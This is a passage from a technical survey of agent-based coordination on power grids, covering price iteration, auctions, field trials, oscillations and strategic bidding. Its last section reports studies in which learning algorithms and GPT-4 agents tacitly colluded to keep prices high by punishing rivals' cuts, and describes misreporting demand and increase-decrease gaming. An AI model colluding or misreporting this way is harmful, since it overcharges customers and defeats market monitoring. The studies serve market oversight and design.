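Price iteration reaches the same result without the formulas. Its mathematical name is dual decomposition. The central problem is to maximise the total value while keeping the total power at or below 15. Putting a price *p* on the limit turns this into maximising

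[*v*₁(*x*₁) − *p* *x*₁] + [*v*₂(*x*₂) − *p* *x*₂] + [*v*₃(*x*₃) − *p* *x*₃] + 15*p*

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the agents' value formulas. Each bracket concerns only one agent, so each agent can maximise its own bracket privately. The coordinator only has to find the right price. It starts at zero and, after each round, raises the price by 0.2 times the excess demand. If demand is below the limit, the same rule lowers the price, though never below zero.

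| Round | Price | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 6.20 | 4.20 | 18.60 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 7.48 | 5.48 | 3.48 | 16.44 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 7.19 | 5.19 | 3.19 | 15.58 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 7.08 | 5.08 | 3.08 | 15.23 |
| Settled | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Raising the price by 1 cuts total demand by 3, so each correction removes 0.2 × 3, or 60 per cent, of the excess. Demand falls smoothly here, but overly large price steps would make it swing above and below the limit.

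The agents must not act on these numbers until the price has settled. If they drew what they asked for in the first round, they would overload the feeder by 60 per cent, and even in the fourth round they would exceed the limit by about 4 per cent. In this example, the coordinator could avoid an overload by starting from a price of 10. Demand would then approach 15 from below, and an interrupted negotiation would leave capacity unused. That protection is lost if the limit drops or the agents' needs grow during the negotiation.

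A related method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), adds a penalty for disagreement between neighbouring parts of the problem. The penalty helps the rounds converge when this is difficult with plain price iteration. Muszynski and colleagues note that engineers often use ADMM to split power-flow calculations between feeders or owners.

### When the price gives the best answer

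The negotiated shares matched the central optimum because the problem was convex, meaning roughly that each extra kilowatt was worth less than the one before and that agents could take any amount within the limit. Many real devices don't meet these conditions. For example, if three chargers share the 15-kilowatt feeder, each might either draw 7 kilowatts or stay off. If a charge is worth 35 to each, or 5 per kilowatt, all three ask for power at any price below 5, for a total of 21 kilowatts, and none does at any price above 5. A central optimiser would run two chargers, but no price produces that result, so the auctioneer needs an extra rule, such as drawing lots. The problem shrinks when there are hundreds of chargers with slightly different bids, because the mismatch is then at most about one charger's load.

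Generators cause similar trouble because starting them is expensive. On the Olympic Peninsula, a generator's agent asked a high price to start, then a very low one for the next few intervals so that the market wouldn't shut the generator down before its minimum running time ended. This worked, but the auctioneer cleared the market one interval at a time, so it couldn't weigh the cost of a start against the benefit of the whole run.

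The bids also have to be truthful, since an agent that overstates its needs takes power that is worth more to another agent. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction*, Kok (2010) assumes a market of many agents of similar size, where none gains by misstating its costs, but a feeder with three agents doesn't meet that assumption.

For some devices, it isn't clear what a truthful bid would be. Kok contrasts a gas generator, whose running cost depends mainly on fuel and maintenance, with a battery. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its agent has to guess from past prices what will count as cheap, so even an honest agent can bid badly if its forecast is poor.

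| | Contract net | Double auction | Price iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents send | Offers for one task | Bids or whole demand curves | The amount they would take at the latest price |
| Rounds before acting | One, or more if nobody suitable bids | One | Several |
| Best suited to | Separate jobs, such as finding backup power for a hospital | One limit shared by many devices | Plans that cover several hours or several lines |
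| Poorly suited to | Capacity that each award uses up | Needs that depend on several prices at once | Decisions that can't wait for the price to settle |

A double auction is the natural choice for a single congested feeder because it needs only one round. Price iteration is more useful when an agent can't express its needs as one curve. For example, if a car has all night to charge, how much power it should draw at two in the morning depends on the price at three. The coordinator can announce prices for each hour and each line that might be overloaded, and the car's agent can reply with a complete charging plan.

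### PowerMatcher

PowerMatcher, a Dutch system from 2004, is a double auction arranged as a tree. At the bottom, a device agent represents each heat pump, battery or generator. The agent's bid is a demand function, which gives the power the device would draw at every possible price, with negative numbers for power it would produce.

Concentrator agents sit above the device agents. A concentrator adds up the demand functions it receives and passes the sum upwards as if it came from a single device. At the top, the auctioneer finds the price at which supply equals demand and sends it back down the tree. Each device agent then looks up in its own bid how much to draw or produce at that price. An optional objective agent can add a bid on behalf of the system operator, for instance to increase local generation when a transformer is overloaded. Agents send a new bid only when their situation has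 changed noticeably, usually no more than once every few minutes.

The tree makes the system practical for large numbers of devices. If each concentrator combines two bids, doubling the number of devices adds only one layer. About a thousand devices need ten layers and a million need twenty, so the number of successive steps grows with the logarithm of the number of devices. The total number of additions still grows in proportion to the number of devices, but the concentrators in each layer can work at the same time.

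In *Dynamic Pricing by Scalable Energy Management Systems*, Kok, Roossien and colleagues (2012) tested whether a price could get through such a tree quickly enough to serve a million households. They built one complete path from a real home to the utility's computers and simulated the data traffic from the missing branches. A new price took four minutes on average to reach the devices, within their target of five. They calculated that it would take 30 seconds without some delays caused by their test setup.

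The first field test, in 2006, was designed to compensate for errors in wind forecasts. Dutch electricity traders have to pay when their supply and demand differ from the plan they submitted. Kok reports that PowerMatcher reduced this imbalance by 40 to 43 per cent in a portfolio with a wind turbine, a heat and power plant, a cold store, an emergency generator and a heat pump. But Schaeffer, Warmer and colleagues (2007) explain in *Field Tests Applying Multi-Agent Technology for Distributed Control* that the agents controlled real equipment in only one research house, and that computer models simulated the response of the other installations. The test therefore shows that agents could trade on live data, but gives much weaker evidence that the industrial equipment would have followed their instructions.

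Technical faults also stopped the system several times and left the research house unacceptably cold. The team then added a backup so that ordinary heating controls take over whenever the market fails.

A second test used small household generators that burn gas to produce both heat and electricity. The team equipped ten, but the results come from five. When ordinary thermostats controlled the generators, they hardly changed the peak load on the substation, because they ran when a home needed heat, regardless of the neighbourhood's demand for electricity. With PowerMatcher, each generator filled its hot-water tank when electricity demand was high, and the peak fell by 30 per cent. The test took place in an unusually warm May, when the homes needed only hot water. Kok's figure of a 50 per cent cut in winter comes from a simulation.

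A larger trial, PowerMatching City, connected 22 homes near Groningen. It cut the peak at their shared substation by 15 per cent, half the reduction in the five-generator test, but the trial also had other goals. The homes absorbed up to 60 per cent of the imbalance from a wind turbine, whose output the team had scaled down to match their consumption. The trial also tested concentrators that altered the bids and prices passing through the tree, so that one part of the network could respond to a local problem without changing the price for everyone.

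### The Olympic Peninsula trial

The Olympic Peninsula trial used a double auction to control real equipment from spring 2006 to March 2007. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran it for the US Department of Energy. It included 112 homes, five water pumps with a combined load of about 150 kilowatts, two diesel generators of 175 and 600 kilowatts and a 30-kilowatt microturbine. The diesel generators couldn't feed the grid, so they reduced demand on it by supplying their own building, a load of about 170 kilowatts.

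The project divided the homes evenly among real-time prices, time-of-day prices, fixed prices and a control group. Customers kept paying their normal electricity bills. The project gave them accounts containing real money, deducted the cost of their electricity at the experimental prices, and paid out whatever remained.

The researchers limited the power the feeder could import. From April to late September the limit was 1,500 kilowatts, which demand never reached. It was then 500 kilowatts until 8 December and 750 for the rest of the winter. In more than 100,000 auctions, the feeder exceeded its limit once, carrying 520 kilowatts for five minutes during the 500-kilowatt period because the loads that couldn't respond needed more than all the sellers together had offered.

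Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the market cut peak demand by about 5 per cent under the 750-kilowatt limit and by up to 20 per cent under the 500-kilowatt limit. The flow through the feeder fell further, by an average of 19 per cent under the higher limit and 30 per cent under the lower, because this reduction includes the power from local generators. All these figures compare the measured load with an estimate, based on the agents' bids, of what the devices would have used at a constant price.

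The market was least effective in the coldest weather. During a very cold week in early December, few homes were warm enough to postpone heating, and demand stayed close to what it would have been without the market. When the researchers raised the limit that Friday, demand rose above its normal level for nearly half a day while the postponed loads caught up. A utility that relies on flexible demand in the coldest week of the year needs to know how much demand will still be flexible then.

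Homes on a simpler scheme, in which prices followed a fixed timetable, used the least energy during the morning and evening peaks of that autumn. Real-time prices, however, take effect only when the feeder is short of capacity, and they can also respond to unexpected shortages.

The trial has other limits. The feeder was virtual. Its equipment was spread over several places, including some homes in Oregon, and the software treated it as if it were all on one line, so a mistake couldn't have overloaded a real cable. The homes that responded to prices contributed only about 75 kilowatts of controlled load, and most of the generators were simulated. One central computer cleared the market, so the trial didn't test whether agents can manage without a central auctioneer. Internet connections to the devices were sometimes unreliable, but the devices almost always ran well on their default settings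 until the connection returned.

People had to accept the agents too. The water utility's pump operator feared that the reservoirs would run low, so the two sides agreed that the market could hold back the pumps only while the water was within three feet of full. Some residents complained that when electricity was cheap at night, their heating warmed the house above the temperature they had set, and the project moved them to settings without this feature.

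### The larger Pacific Northwest project

Battelle's *Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration Project Technology Performance Report* (2015) covers a much larger project that followed in the same region, a $179 million programme in five states with ten utilities and the University of Washington. Its agents exchanged forecasts reaching several days ahead instead of bidding in an auction. Predicted energy costs went one way and predicted demand went the other, which makes the design closer to price iteration.

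About half of the system's main parts performed well. The project forecast wind power accurately, calculated price signals for 14 zones and passed them between sites. It had less success in getting equipment to respond. Utilities limited how often the system could call on their devices, and customer agreements often allowed only a certain number of responses a month. These limits suit a programme that handles a few emergencies a year, but a market that adjusts demand every few minutes needs devices that can respond all the time. Much of the data was also unusable.

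The project was too small to affect the regional grid. Its best-known estimate, an 8 per cent cut in the region's peak load, comes from an IBM simulation in which 30 per cent of all load responded to the price signals. When data collection ended, the project switched off the negotiation system because the Bonneville Power Administration, which operates the regional transmission grid, had never tied the signals to its own operations.

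## Preventing oscillation when agents react to one another

The three agents that share a 15-kilowatt feeder settled on a price of 3 because the coordinator raised the price by only 0.2 for every kilowatt of excess demand. Suppose this step is 0.7 instead. At a price of zero the agents still ask for 24 kilowatts, 9 too many, so the coordinator raises the price to 6.3. The third agent now buys nothing and the other two ask for 5.4 kilowatts between them. That leaves 9.6 kilowatts unsold, which would bring the price below zero under the same rule, so the coordinator sets it to zero and the agents ask for 24 kilowatts again.

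The price alternates between 0 and 6.3 without end, although every agent answers each price correctly and the coordinator follows its rule.

### When corrections are too large

Near the right price all three agents are buying, and raising the price by 1 cuts their demand by 3 kilowatts. If the price is too high by *e*, demand is 3*e* below the limit, and a coordinator with step *s* lowers the price by 3*se*. The error in the next round is therefore

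*e* − 3*se* = (1 − 3*s*) *e*

The error shrinks only if 1 − 3*s* lies between −1 and 1, so the step has to be below 2/3. A correction may overshoot, but by less than the original error. With a step of 1/3, the first correction removes the error completely. With 0.7, the error changes sign and grows by 10 per cent each round. A price that starts at 3.1 looks almost right for the first dozen rounds, but after about 36 rounds it swings across the full range. The swing then stops growing, because the price can't fall below zero and the third agent has dropped out at the top of the range.

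The safe step also depends on how many agents respond. Each agent here buys 1 kilowatt less when the price rises by 1, so with *n* agents the step must stay below 2/*n*. A step of 0.2 is safe for three or nine agents, but with eleven the price never settles. A utility that tunes its market in a pilot and then signs up more customers may exceed that limit without changing any software.

Late data also lower the limit on the step size. If the coordinator works from demand figures that are one round old, the step for three agents has to be below 1/3. If the figures are three rounds old, even a step of 0.2 is too large. The same arithmetic applies to a central controller that sends orders instead of prices, so central control doesn't remove the problem.

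### The cobweb effect

When agents negotiate a price, engineers can forbid them to act until it settles. But under many pricing schemes, devices act on every price, so power swings along with the price. Economists call this the cobweb effect, after the pattern it makes on a chart of supply and demand.

Thomas and Tesfatsion (2018), in *Braided Cobwebs*, simulated 500 households whose air conditioners respond to prices announced a day ahead. One supplier buys power for all of them on the wholesale market and passes the price on. It buys the amount they used yesterday, hour by hour, on the assumption that tomorrow's demand will be the same. Low demand on Monday therefore leads to a low price on Wednesday. Households respond by turning up the cooling, which leads to a high price on Friday. Tuesday and Thursday belong to a separate cycle.

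In one of their examples, demand starts at 11 megawatts. The wholesale price for this amount is $18.40 per megawatt-hour, and at that price the households use 74 megawatts. The price for 74 megawatts is $43.68, which cuts their use to 24. The swings gradually shrink towards 46 megawatts because the supply curve is less steep than the demand curve. If it were steeper, the swings would grow. A percentage mark-up makes the swings larger because it magnifies every change in the wholesale price. Here, a mark-up of 25 per cent would be enough to keep them going for ever.

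In this scheme, a single company sets everyone's price without negotiation, and its out-of-date estimate of demand causes the swings. Thomas and Tesfatsion found that even where the swings died out, households were worse off on marked-up dynamic prices than on a flat rate. They recommend more research on schemes in which customers' devices also send information back, as in a double auction.

### How air conditioners fall into step

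An auction that collects fresh bids avoids the supplier's bad forecast, but its devices can still fall into acting in unison. In *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, Nazir and Hiskens (2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid every five minutes. The feeder could carry 70 per cent of their combined maximum power. Each unit bid between $10 and $50 per megawatt-hour, raising its bid as its room got warmer.

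The rooms started at different temperatures. For the first six hours the price was $42, so most units stayed off while their rooms warmed up. A room stopped warming once its unit bid enough to buy power, and by about minute 200 the temperatures had nearly converged. Ordinarily some units run while others are off, which keeps their total demand fairly steady, but the long period at a high price had removed this variation.

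When the price dropped to $20, almost all the units bid enough to run. The auction raised the price to keep demand within the feeder's limit, and demand stayed flat for several hours. At minute 720 the price fell to $9, which was too low to hold back the units competing for power. They cooled their rooms and switched off at similar times, and total demand swung widely, repeatedly hitting the limit.

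Giving the homes different target temperatures didn't stop the oscillation, because the price had brought every room to a similar distance from its own target. Demand fluctuated sharply even when the price moved only between $20 and $30, because the bid curves had similar slopes. In another run, the feeder limit contributed by making units wait and then letting them run in groups.

Nazir and Hiskens (2018), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination*, derived a simple test for such a market. The share of a disturbance that remains after one market interval is

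*a* − *g* × *b* × *k*

where *a* is the share of its stored energy that a device keeps, *g* is how fast it charges (or cools the room), *b* is the steepness of its bid curve and *k* is how strongly a higher bid raises its chance of running. As with the price step, the result must lie between −1 and 1. In their two examples it is 0.8, which settles, and −1.175, which doesn't. The most troublesome combination is a badly insulated house with a large air conditioner and a steep bid curve. But the formula ignores feeder limits and the rest periods that stop units from switching too often. Both can cause swings, so a market that passes the test may still oscillate.

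### Batteries that follow the same price

These air conditioners were simulated, but home batteries in the Netherlands have caused a similar problem on a real grid. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, publishes data on shortages and surpluses within minutes. Companies use the data to forecast the price for being out of balance, and they earn money by charging batteries during a surplus and discharging them during a shortage. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025), a thesis on the Dutch battery company Zonneplan, reports that so many batteries suddenly did this at once that the system began to oscillate, and more quarter-hours swung between shortage and surplus. Zonneplan's revenue from the strategy has declined since August 2024, mainly because charging became more expensive but also because of these swings.

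TenneT tried publishing its data after five minutes instead of two. Spectral, an energy software company, reports that two-way swings were just as common with the longer delay. TenneT reversed the change and began adjusting the algorithm that dispatches its own reserves. A longer delay may discourage some companies from reacting, but the others then react to older data. The batteries may not be the only cause of the swings. TenneT also joined a European platform for sharing reserves, which affected prices and how much reserve it used.

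A simulation of the Belgian grid suggests that batteries reacting to the same price help balance the grid only up to a point. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated batteries to market data from 2023. The grid operator publishes a price every minute, with a two-minute delay, and each battery discharges above one price and charges below another. With 200 megawatts of batteries, the cost of balancing the grid fell by about 12.5 per cent. With more than that, the batteries increasingly overshot, and the operator had to buy reserves to correct the overshoot. From 450 megawatts, balancing cost more than it had without the added batteries.

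The owners still made a profit at that point, so falling returns wouldn't have stopped them in time. The simulated batteries did not account for their own effect on the price, and more sophisticated ones might cope better. Forbidding the practice may not work. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) found that companies react to these prices even where the rules prohibit it.

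*A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) warns that simultaneous responses to a national price can also cause problems where local networks meet the transmission grid, and proposes a price that takes congestion into account.

### A grid game with AI-equipped operators

Agents can also push a system into a bad state and leave it there. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated grid in which generators choose how much to produce and aggregators choose how much load to serve. Each of these operators has its own costs or revenue, and all face a heavy penalty if total supply and demand don't match. They take turns in random order, usually choosing an option with a high payoff but sometimes a poor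 one.

The researchers gave some operators one AI capability at a time. They tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 adopters among the generators and the same number among the aggregators, and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 turns per run.

| AI capability | How the game represents it | What happened as more operators had it |
|---|---|---|
| More options and information | The operator can consider every possible output or load, while others consider only those close to their current choice | Many runs drifted to a much worse state |
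| Faster decisions | The operator gets more turns | The system settled at a stable level |
| More reliable communication | The operator is half as likely to lose its connection | The system settled at a stable level |
| Better choices | The operator picks the best option more often | The system settled at a stable level |

The system-wide score has no natural unit, and its best value is close to zero. When one operator of each type had the wider choice of options, the score rose slowly towards that value. When a few more of each type had it, the score reached that value faster and mostly stayed there. (The paper's text gives six of each type for this case, but its figure labels imply three.) As the number of operators with the wider choice increased further, more runs fell towards −4.5 million. In the researchers' copy of the original game, where every operator could consider every option,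 no run that fell to this level recovered.

Tapia and colleagues think that the operators without AI steadied the system because they could make only small changes to their settings. If one made a poor choice, the next could make up for it. An AI-equipped operator could jump to a setting far from its current one, and the operators that followed often couldn't compensate. Those later operators might be of the wrong type, have too little room to adjust or make mistakes too.

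When the researchers restricted the AI-equipped operators to nearby options as well, the system settled at about −970,000. That avoided the worst outcome but was far below the roughly −15,000 reached with only a few unrestricted AI operators. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider range of options might do better.

"AI" in this game means little more than a longer list of options, and the mistakes are drawn at random. Tapia and colleagues warn that they tested only one algorithm in one implementation, and they couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they built on. The game also doesn't model overloaded lines. The game's results give a reason to limit how far an agent may move its equipment in one step, but they are weak evidence about any particular AI product.

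### Detecting swings early

Averages can hide an oscillation. In the three-agent example, demand alternates between 24 and 5.4 kilowatts, so a meter that averages over two rounds shows 14.7, just inside the limit. Bruninx and colleagues found the same effect in Belgium. As they added batteries, the one-minute imbalances grew, while the 15-minute averages used for billing barely changed. Operators therefore need measurements several times faster than the swings they are looking for.

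Grid operators can also count how often they have to correct in both directions within one billing period. TenneT's *balance delta* page describes a "regulation state", which the company determines for each period from the reserves it activated. An increase in periods with corrections in both directions revealed the Dutch problem.

Monitoring the devices' temperatures can give an earlier warning. In *Analysis of synchronization in load ensembles*, Nazir and Hiskens divide the temperature range into narrow bands and measure the largest share of devices in any one band, the number of bands in use, and the distance between the warmest and coldest. In the simulation with 1,000 air conditioners, temperatures had aligned more than eight hours before the large swings began, so an operator watching these figures would have had time to act.

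An operator can also test the market by changing the price slightly and measuring how much demand changes. If a coordinator adjusts prices in rounds, the change in demand per unit of price, multiplied by the step size, must stay well below 2. The operator should repeat the test as more devices join.

### Remedies and their costs

Smaller steps are the simplest remedy, but they slow the correction. With a step of 0.05, the coordinator could serve up to 39 agents like those in the example instead of nine. But for the original three, it would need about 28 corrections to remove 99 per cent of the excess demand, compared with about five at a step of 0.2.

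Limiting the rate of change reduces the swings but may not end them. If the coordinator keeps its step of 0.7 but can change the price by at most 1 per round, a small disturbance grows until the price alternates between about 2.5 and 3.5. Demand then alternates between 16.5 and 13.5 kilowatts. This is much better than alternating between 24 and 5.4, but demand still exceeds the limit every other round. Rate limits also slow the response to a real emergency. The Corner's *Red Eléctrica Warns Spain Is Again at Risk of Blackout* reports that Spain's grid operator linked sharp voltage swings both to abrupt schedule changes, particularly at renewable plants, and to conventional plants that took too long to correct the voltage.

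Random delays spread out a response that would otherwise come all at once. If 1,000 air conditioners each wait up to half an hour before reacting to a lower price, demand rises gradually instead of jumping. The average wait is 15 minutes, which would be too long in a shortage, so it makes sense to delay switching on but let devices switch off immediately. Random selection can still fail to prevent synchronisation. Nazir and Hiskens simulated a scheme that switched randomly chosen air conditioners on and then off again in a regular pattern, and in mild weather the scheme itself synchronised their temperatures.

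Varied bid curves keep devices from all switching at the same price. The curves have to differ in how strongly bids respond to temperature, since different target temperatures weren't enough. If the variety comes from different software, it also reduces the risk from shared flaws. But if a utility varies the curves artificially, it treats households with the same preferences differently, and their bids no longer reflect what they would pay.

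A smoother price also makes devices less likely to react at the same time. Bruninx and colleagues tested a formula that averages the prices of different reserves instead of using the most extreme one. It gave the lowest costs with at least 300 megawatts of batteries, but with fewer batteries the existing formula was cheaper because it drew a stronger response. Tolstrup and colleagues also warn that averaging weakens the signal when power is scarce.

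The most thorough remedy is a supervising layer that predicts how the devices will respond before it sets the price. *Transactive Energy*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a simulation in which many price-responsive devices produced the cobweb effect. Adding a layer that sent the wholesale side information about how flexible demand was removed the oscillation and reduced spikes in price and load.

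Nazir and Hiskens designed a supervisor for a simulated feeder in Austin, Texas, with 1,473 customers and a limit of 8 megawatts. It planned two or three hours ahead and could limit the share of air conditioners in any one temperature band. In one comparison, this limit cut the largest share from 41 to 25 per cent, but the average electricity price rose from $34 to $47 per megawatt-hour and peak demand rose from 5.2 to 8 megawatts. An approximate method kept to the same 25 per cent at an average price of $33, but actual demand differed from the plan by about 3 per cent of the feeder's capacity instead of 1 per cent.

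The Dutch battery companies could accept supervision by selling their capacity to TenneT and following its instructions. In van Rooij's simulation, the best way of doing this earned more than Zonneplan's existing strategy throughout the 15 months studied, partly because the batteries could also earn in quarter-hours that swung in both directions.

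## Guarding against misreporting, collusion and manipulation

The three agents on the 15-kilowatt feeder found the best division of the power because each reported its demand truthfully. Agents that work for different owners have reasons to misreport it. An owner may cheat without knowing it if the agent learns by trial and error that false bids bring better results.

### Understating demand

The first agent's true demand is 10 − *p* kilowatts at a price of *p*. If it reports 7.375 − *p* instead, total reported demand is 21.375 − 3*p*, which equals 15 at a price of 2.125 instead of 3. The agent receives 5.25 kilowatts instead of 7 but pays less for each, and its net benefit (value minus payment) rises from 24.5 to 27.56. The total value of the power falls from 86.5 to 84.2 because some of it goes to agents that need it less.

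The other two agents won't complain, since they get more power at a lower price. All of this comes at the expense of the feeder's owner, whose income falls from 45 to about 31.9.

The gain shrinks quickly as agents multiply. Suppose the feeder grows with the number of agents, *n*, so that the honest price stays at 3 and the first agent's honest share stays at 7 kilowatts. To push the price down by *y*, the agent has to give up (*n* − 1)*y* kilowatts, because each of the others takes *y* more. Its net benefit changes by

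7*y* − (*n*² − 1) *y*² ÷ 2

which is at most 49 ÷ 2(*n*² − 1). That is 3.06 with three agents but only 0.03 with 30, or about a tenth of a per cent of what the agent earns honestly. This is why Kok could assume truthful bids in a large PowerMatcher market. But a company whose software bids for ten of the 30 homes counts as one large agent, not ten small ones.

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism removes the gain from misreporting even with three agents. It divides the power in the same way, but charges each agent the value that the others lose because it takes part. Without the first agent, the other two would take 8 and 6 kilowatts, worth 50 to them. With it they get 5 and 3, worth 41, so the first agent pays 9. By the same calculation, the second pays 8.75 and the third pays 6.75. If the first agent now understates its demand as before, it saves about 4.5 in payment but gives up power worth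 about 6.8. This leaves it 2.3 worse off, which equals the loss in total value.

Securing truthful reports this way reduces the revenue of the feeder's owner from 45 to 24.5. The first agent pays 1.29 per kilowatt and the third pays 2.25, a difference customers may find hard to accept. The auctioneer needs every agent's full demand formula, so agents lose the privacy they had under price iteration. It must also solve the problem again with each agent left out in turn, so a feeder with 1,000 agents requires 1,001 solutions per auction.

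Most operators would start with simpler limits. A minimum price stops buyers from pushing the price too low, and a cap on bids limits how far sellers can overstate their costs. Both do damage when the operator sets them wrongly. On a day when honest bids would clear at 2, a minimum of 3 leaves 3 kilowatts of this feeder's capacity unused. A cap set too low can exclude an honest bid that includes a real start-up cost, as the generators' bids did in the Olympic Peninsula trial.

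### Holding back together

If all three agents subtract 3 from their numbers, their reported demand at a price of zero is exactly 15 kilowatts. They receive the same 7, 5 and 3 kilowatts as before and pay nothing. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism would also charge them nothing, because according to these bids no agent makes the others worse off.

The arrangement is fragile, though, because the third agent could gain about 0.56 by bidding for slightly more, which would get it 3.75 kilowatts at a price of 0.375. It has a reason to hold back only if the others would respond, for example by returning to honest bids, which would cut its net benefit from 13.5 to 4.5. Many economists call behaviour collusion only if a threat like this keeps prices away from the competitive level. The agents need no agreement or messages to maintain the threat, since they can tell from the price that one of them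 has departed from the arrangement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning algorithms discover such threats on their own. Their simulated firms sold competing products and set prices by Q-learning. Each algorithm kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from every price it could charge, given the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated one entry:

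new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* sets the speed of learning and *δ* the weight of future profit. With 15 possible prices per firm, the table had 3,375 entries. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and relied increasingly on the table. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally stopped a session when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

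They measured profit on a scale from 0, for ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, for a monopolist that owned all the firms. In the main setting, two algorithms averaged 85 per cent, three averaged 64 and four averaged 56. To look for punishment, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to the old level. The forced cut left the first algorithm 3 to 4 per cent worse off on average. When they reduced *δ* to 0.35, so that later punishment hardly counted, the average for two algorithms fell from 85 per cent to 16.

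The obvious objection is that algorithms take too long to learn to collude. With mid-range settings, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which is about eight years in a market that clears every five minutes. Profits rose long before the end, and a company could train its algorithm in a simulator, but that training may not carry over. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit measure dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent before it recovered. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and cites work in which Q-learners that experimented enough didn't collude at all.

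High prices can also come from bad learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) discusses the distinction between genuine collusion, in which algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts, and spurious collusion, in which they fail to find a price cut that would be profitable. Both harm customers, but a competitor with better software could end spurious collusion.

Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into much the same market for 42 runs of 300 rounds. If each round lasted five minutes, a run would take 25 hours. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, and wrote itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or the competitor's identity.

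Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested, though a regulator who read the prompts would have found nothing illegal in them. Profits came close to a monopolist's under the prompt that included a reminder not to undermine profitability. Prices were lower under the other, which included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers also rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set higher prices. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions.

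Language models may well bid in energy markets. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that, in a simulated market between neighbours, the models traded more in the early rounds than a simple learning algorithm, which had to experiment first.

### Evidence from electricity markets

Unlike consumer goods markets, electricity markets depend on power lines, and limits on those lines can strongly affect prices. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators on a grid with seven connection points. They trained learning agents for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 scenarios, which differed in demand, generating costs and whether the lines had limits. Prices rose much further above the competitive level in the scenarios with line limits.

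The researchers picked the three most suspicious scenarios and ran three tests on each. First, they forced one generator to pursue short-term profit. In two scenarios, competitors punished it by lowering their bids, then later raised them. When the researchers retrained the agents with little memory or foresight, this punishment disappeared. Finally, they let the generators take turns choosing whatever paid best at the time. Profits rose at first, then mostly fell below the level the agents had learned to sustain.

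The remaining scenario also had high prices but failed every test. Its prices were high because the lines couldn't bring in enough power from elsewhere to replace its generators. Even in the other two scenarios, bids stayed high after the punishment disappeared. A market monitor therefore can't identify collusion from prices alone. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than a conclusion. The training method is another reason for caution, because it used joint information about the market that real competitors wouldn't pool.

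The best field evidence is about shared software. In Australia's national electricity market, batteries' bids can change every five minutes, and most owners use software to set them. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) recalculated the whole market after lowering the price of battery capacity that had been too expensive to sell to the market price. During the evening peak, bids had priced batteries out of profitable sales when those sales would have reduced the profit of other companies' batteries on the same software. The bids gave these competitors' profits about as much weight as the battery's own.

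This appeared only where one provider ran more than roughly 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. As a check, Eschenbaum assembled 500 comparison groups of batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market. However, the estimate assumes that all other bids stay the same, and the battery fleet is growing fast. These findings are based on bids and don't show how the programs arrive at them.

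A regulator could limit each provider's share of competing capacity, but some owners would then be unable to use the software they prefer. Withholding data involves a harder trade-off. After Australia began publishing how full the batteries were in July 2025, bids from the same software became more alike, but the batteries also responded better to scarcity. A regulator who withdrew the data would lose that benefit. Outsiders can also audit public bids, as Eschenbaum did. A market monitor can repeat the test of forcing one agent to change its bid and watching the others, but this requires skilled staff and disturbs a live market unless a good simulator is available.

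### Creating congestion to be paid for relieving it

Many electricity markets set one price for a large zone a day ahead, ignoring the capacity limits of the power lines inside it. If the resulting schedules would overload a line, the grid operator pays some participants to change theirs.

Suppose wind farms fill a line that can carry 100 megawatts out of a coastal region. A gas plant in the region needs €50 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs, and the zone's price is €40, so it should stay off. Instead, its agent offers 30 megawatts at almost nothing and sells them at €40, which overbooks the line by 30 megawatts. The operator lets the plant buy back the 30 megawatts at €20, a better deal for the operator than stopping a wind farm, which would save no fuel. The plant makes €600 an hour without generating any power. The operator has to buy 30 megawatts on the other side of the line at, say,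 €60, so it costs the operator €1,200 an hour to relieve congestion that the plant's offer created.

Engineers call this increase-decrease gaming, and customers can do it too. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (2024) describes a local network whose operator pays customers for reducing their planned consumption. A customer whose charger needs 7 kilowatts could report a plan to use 11 and be paid for giving up the 4 they never needed.

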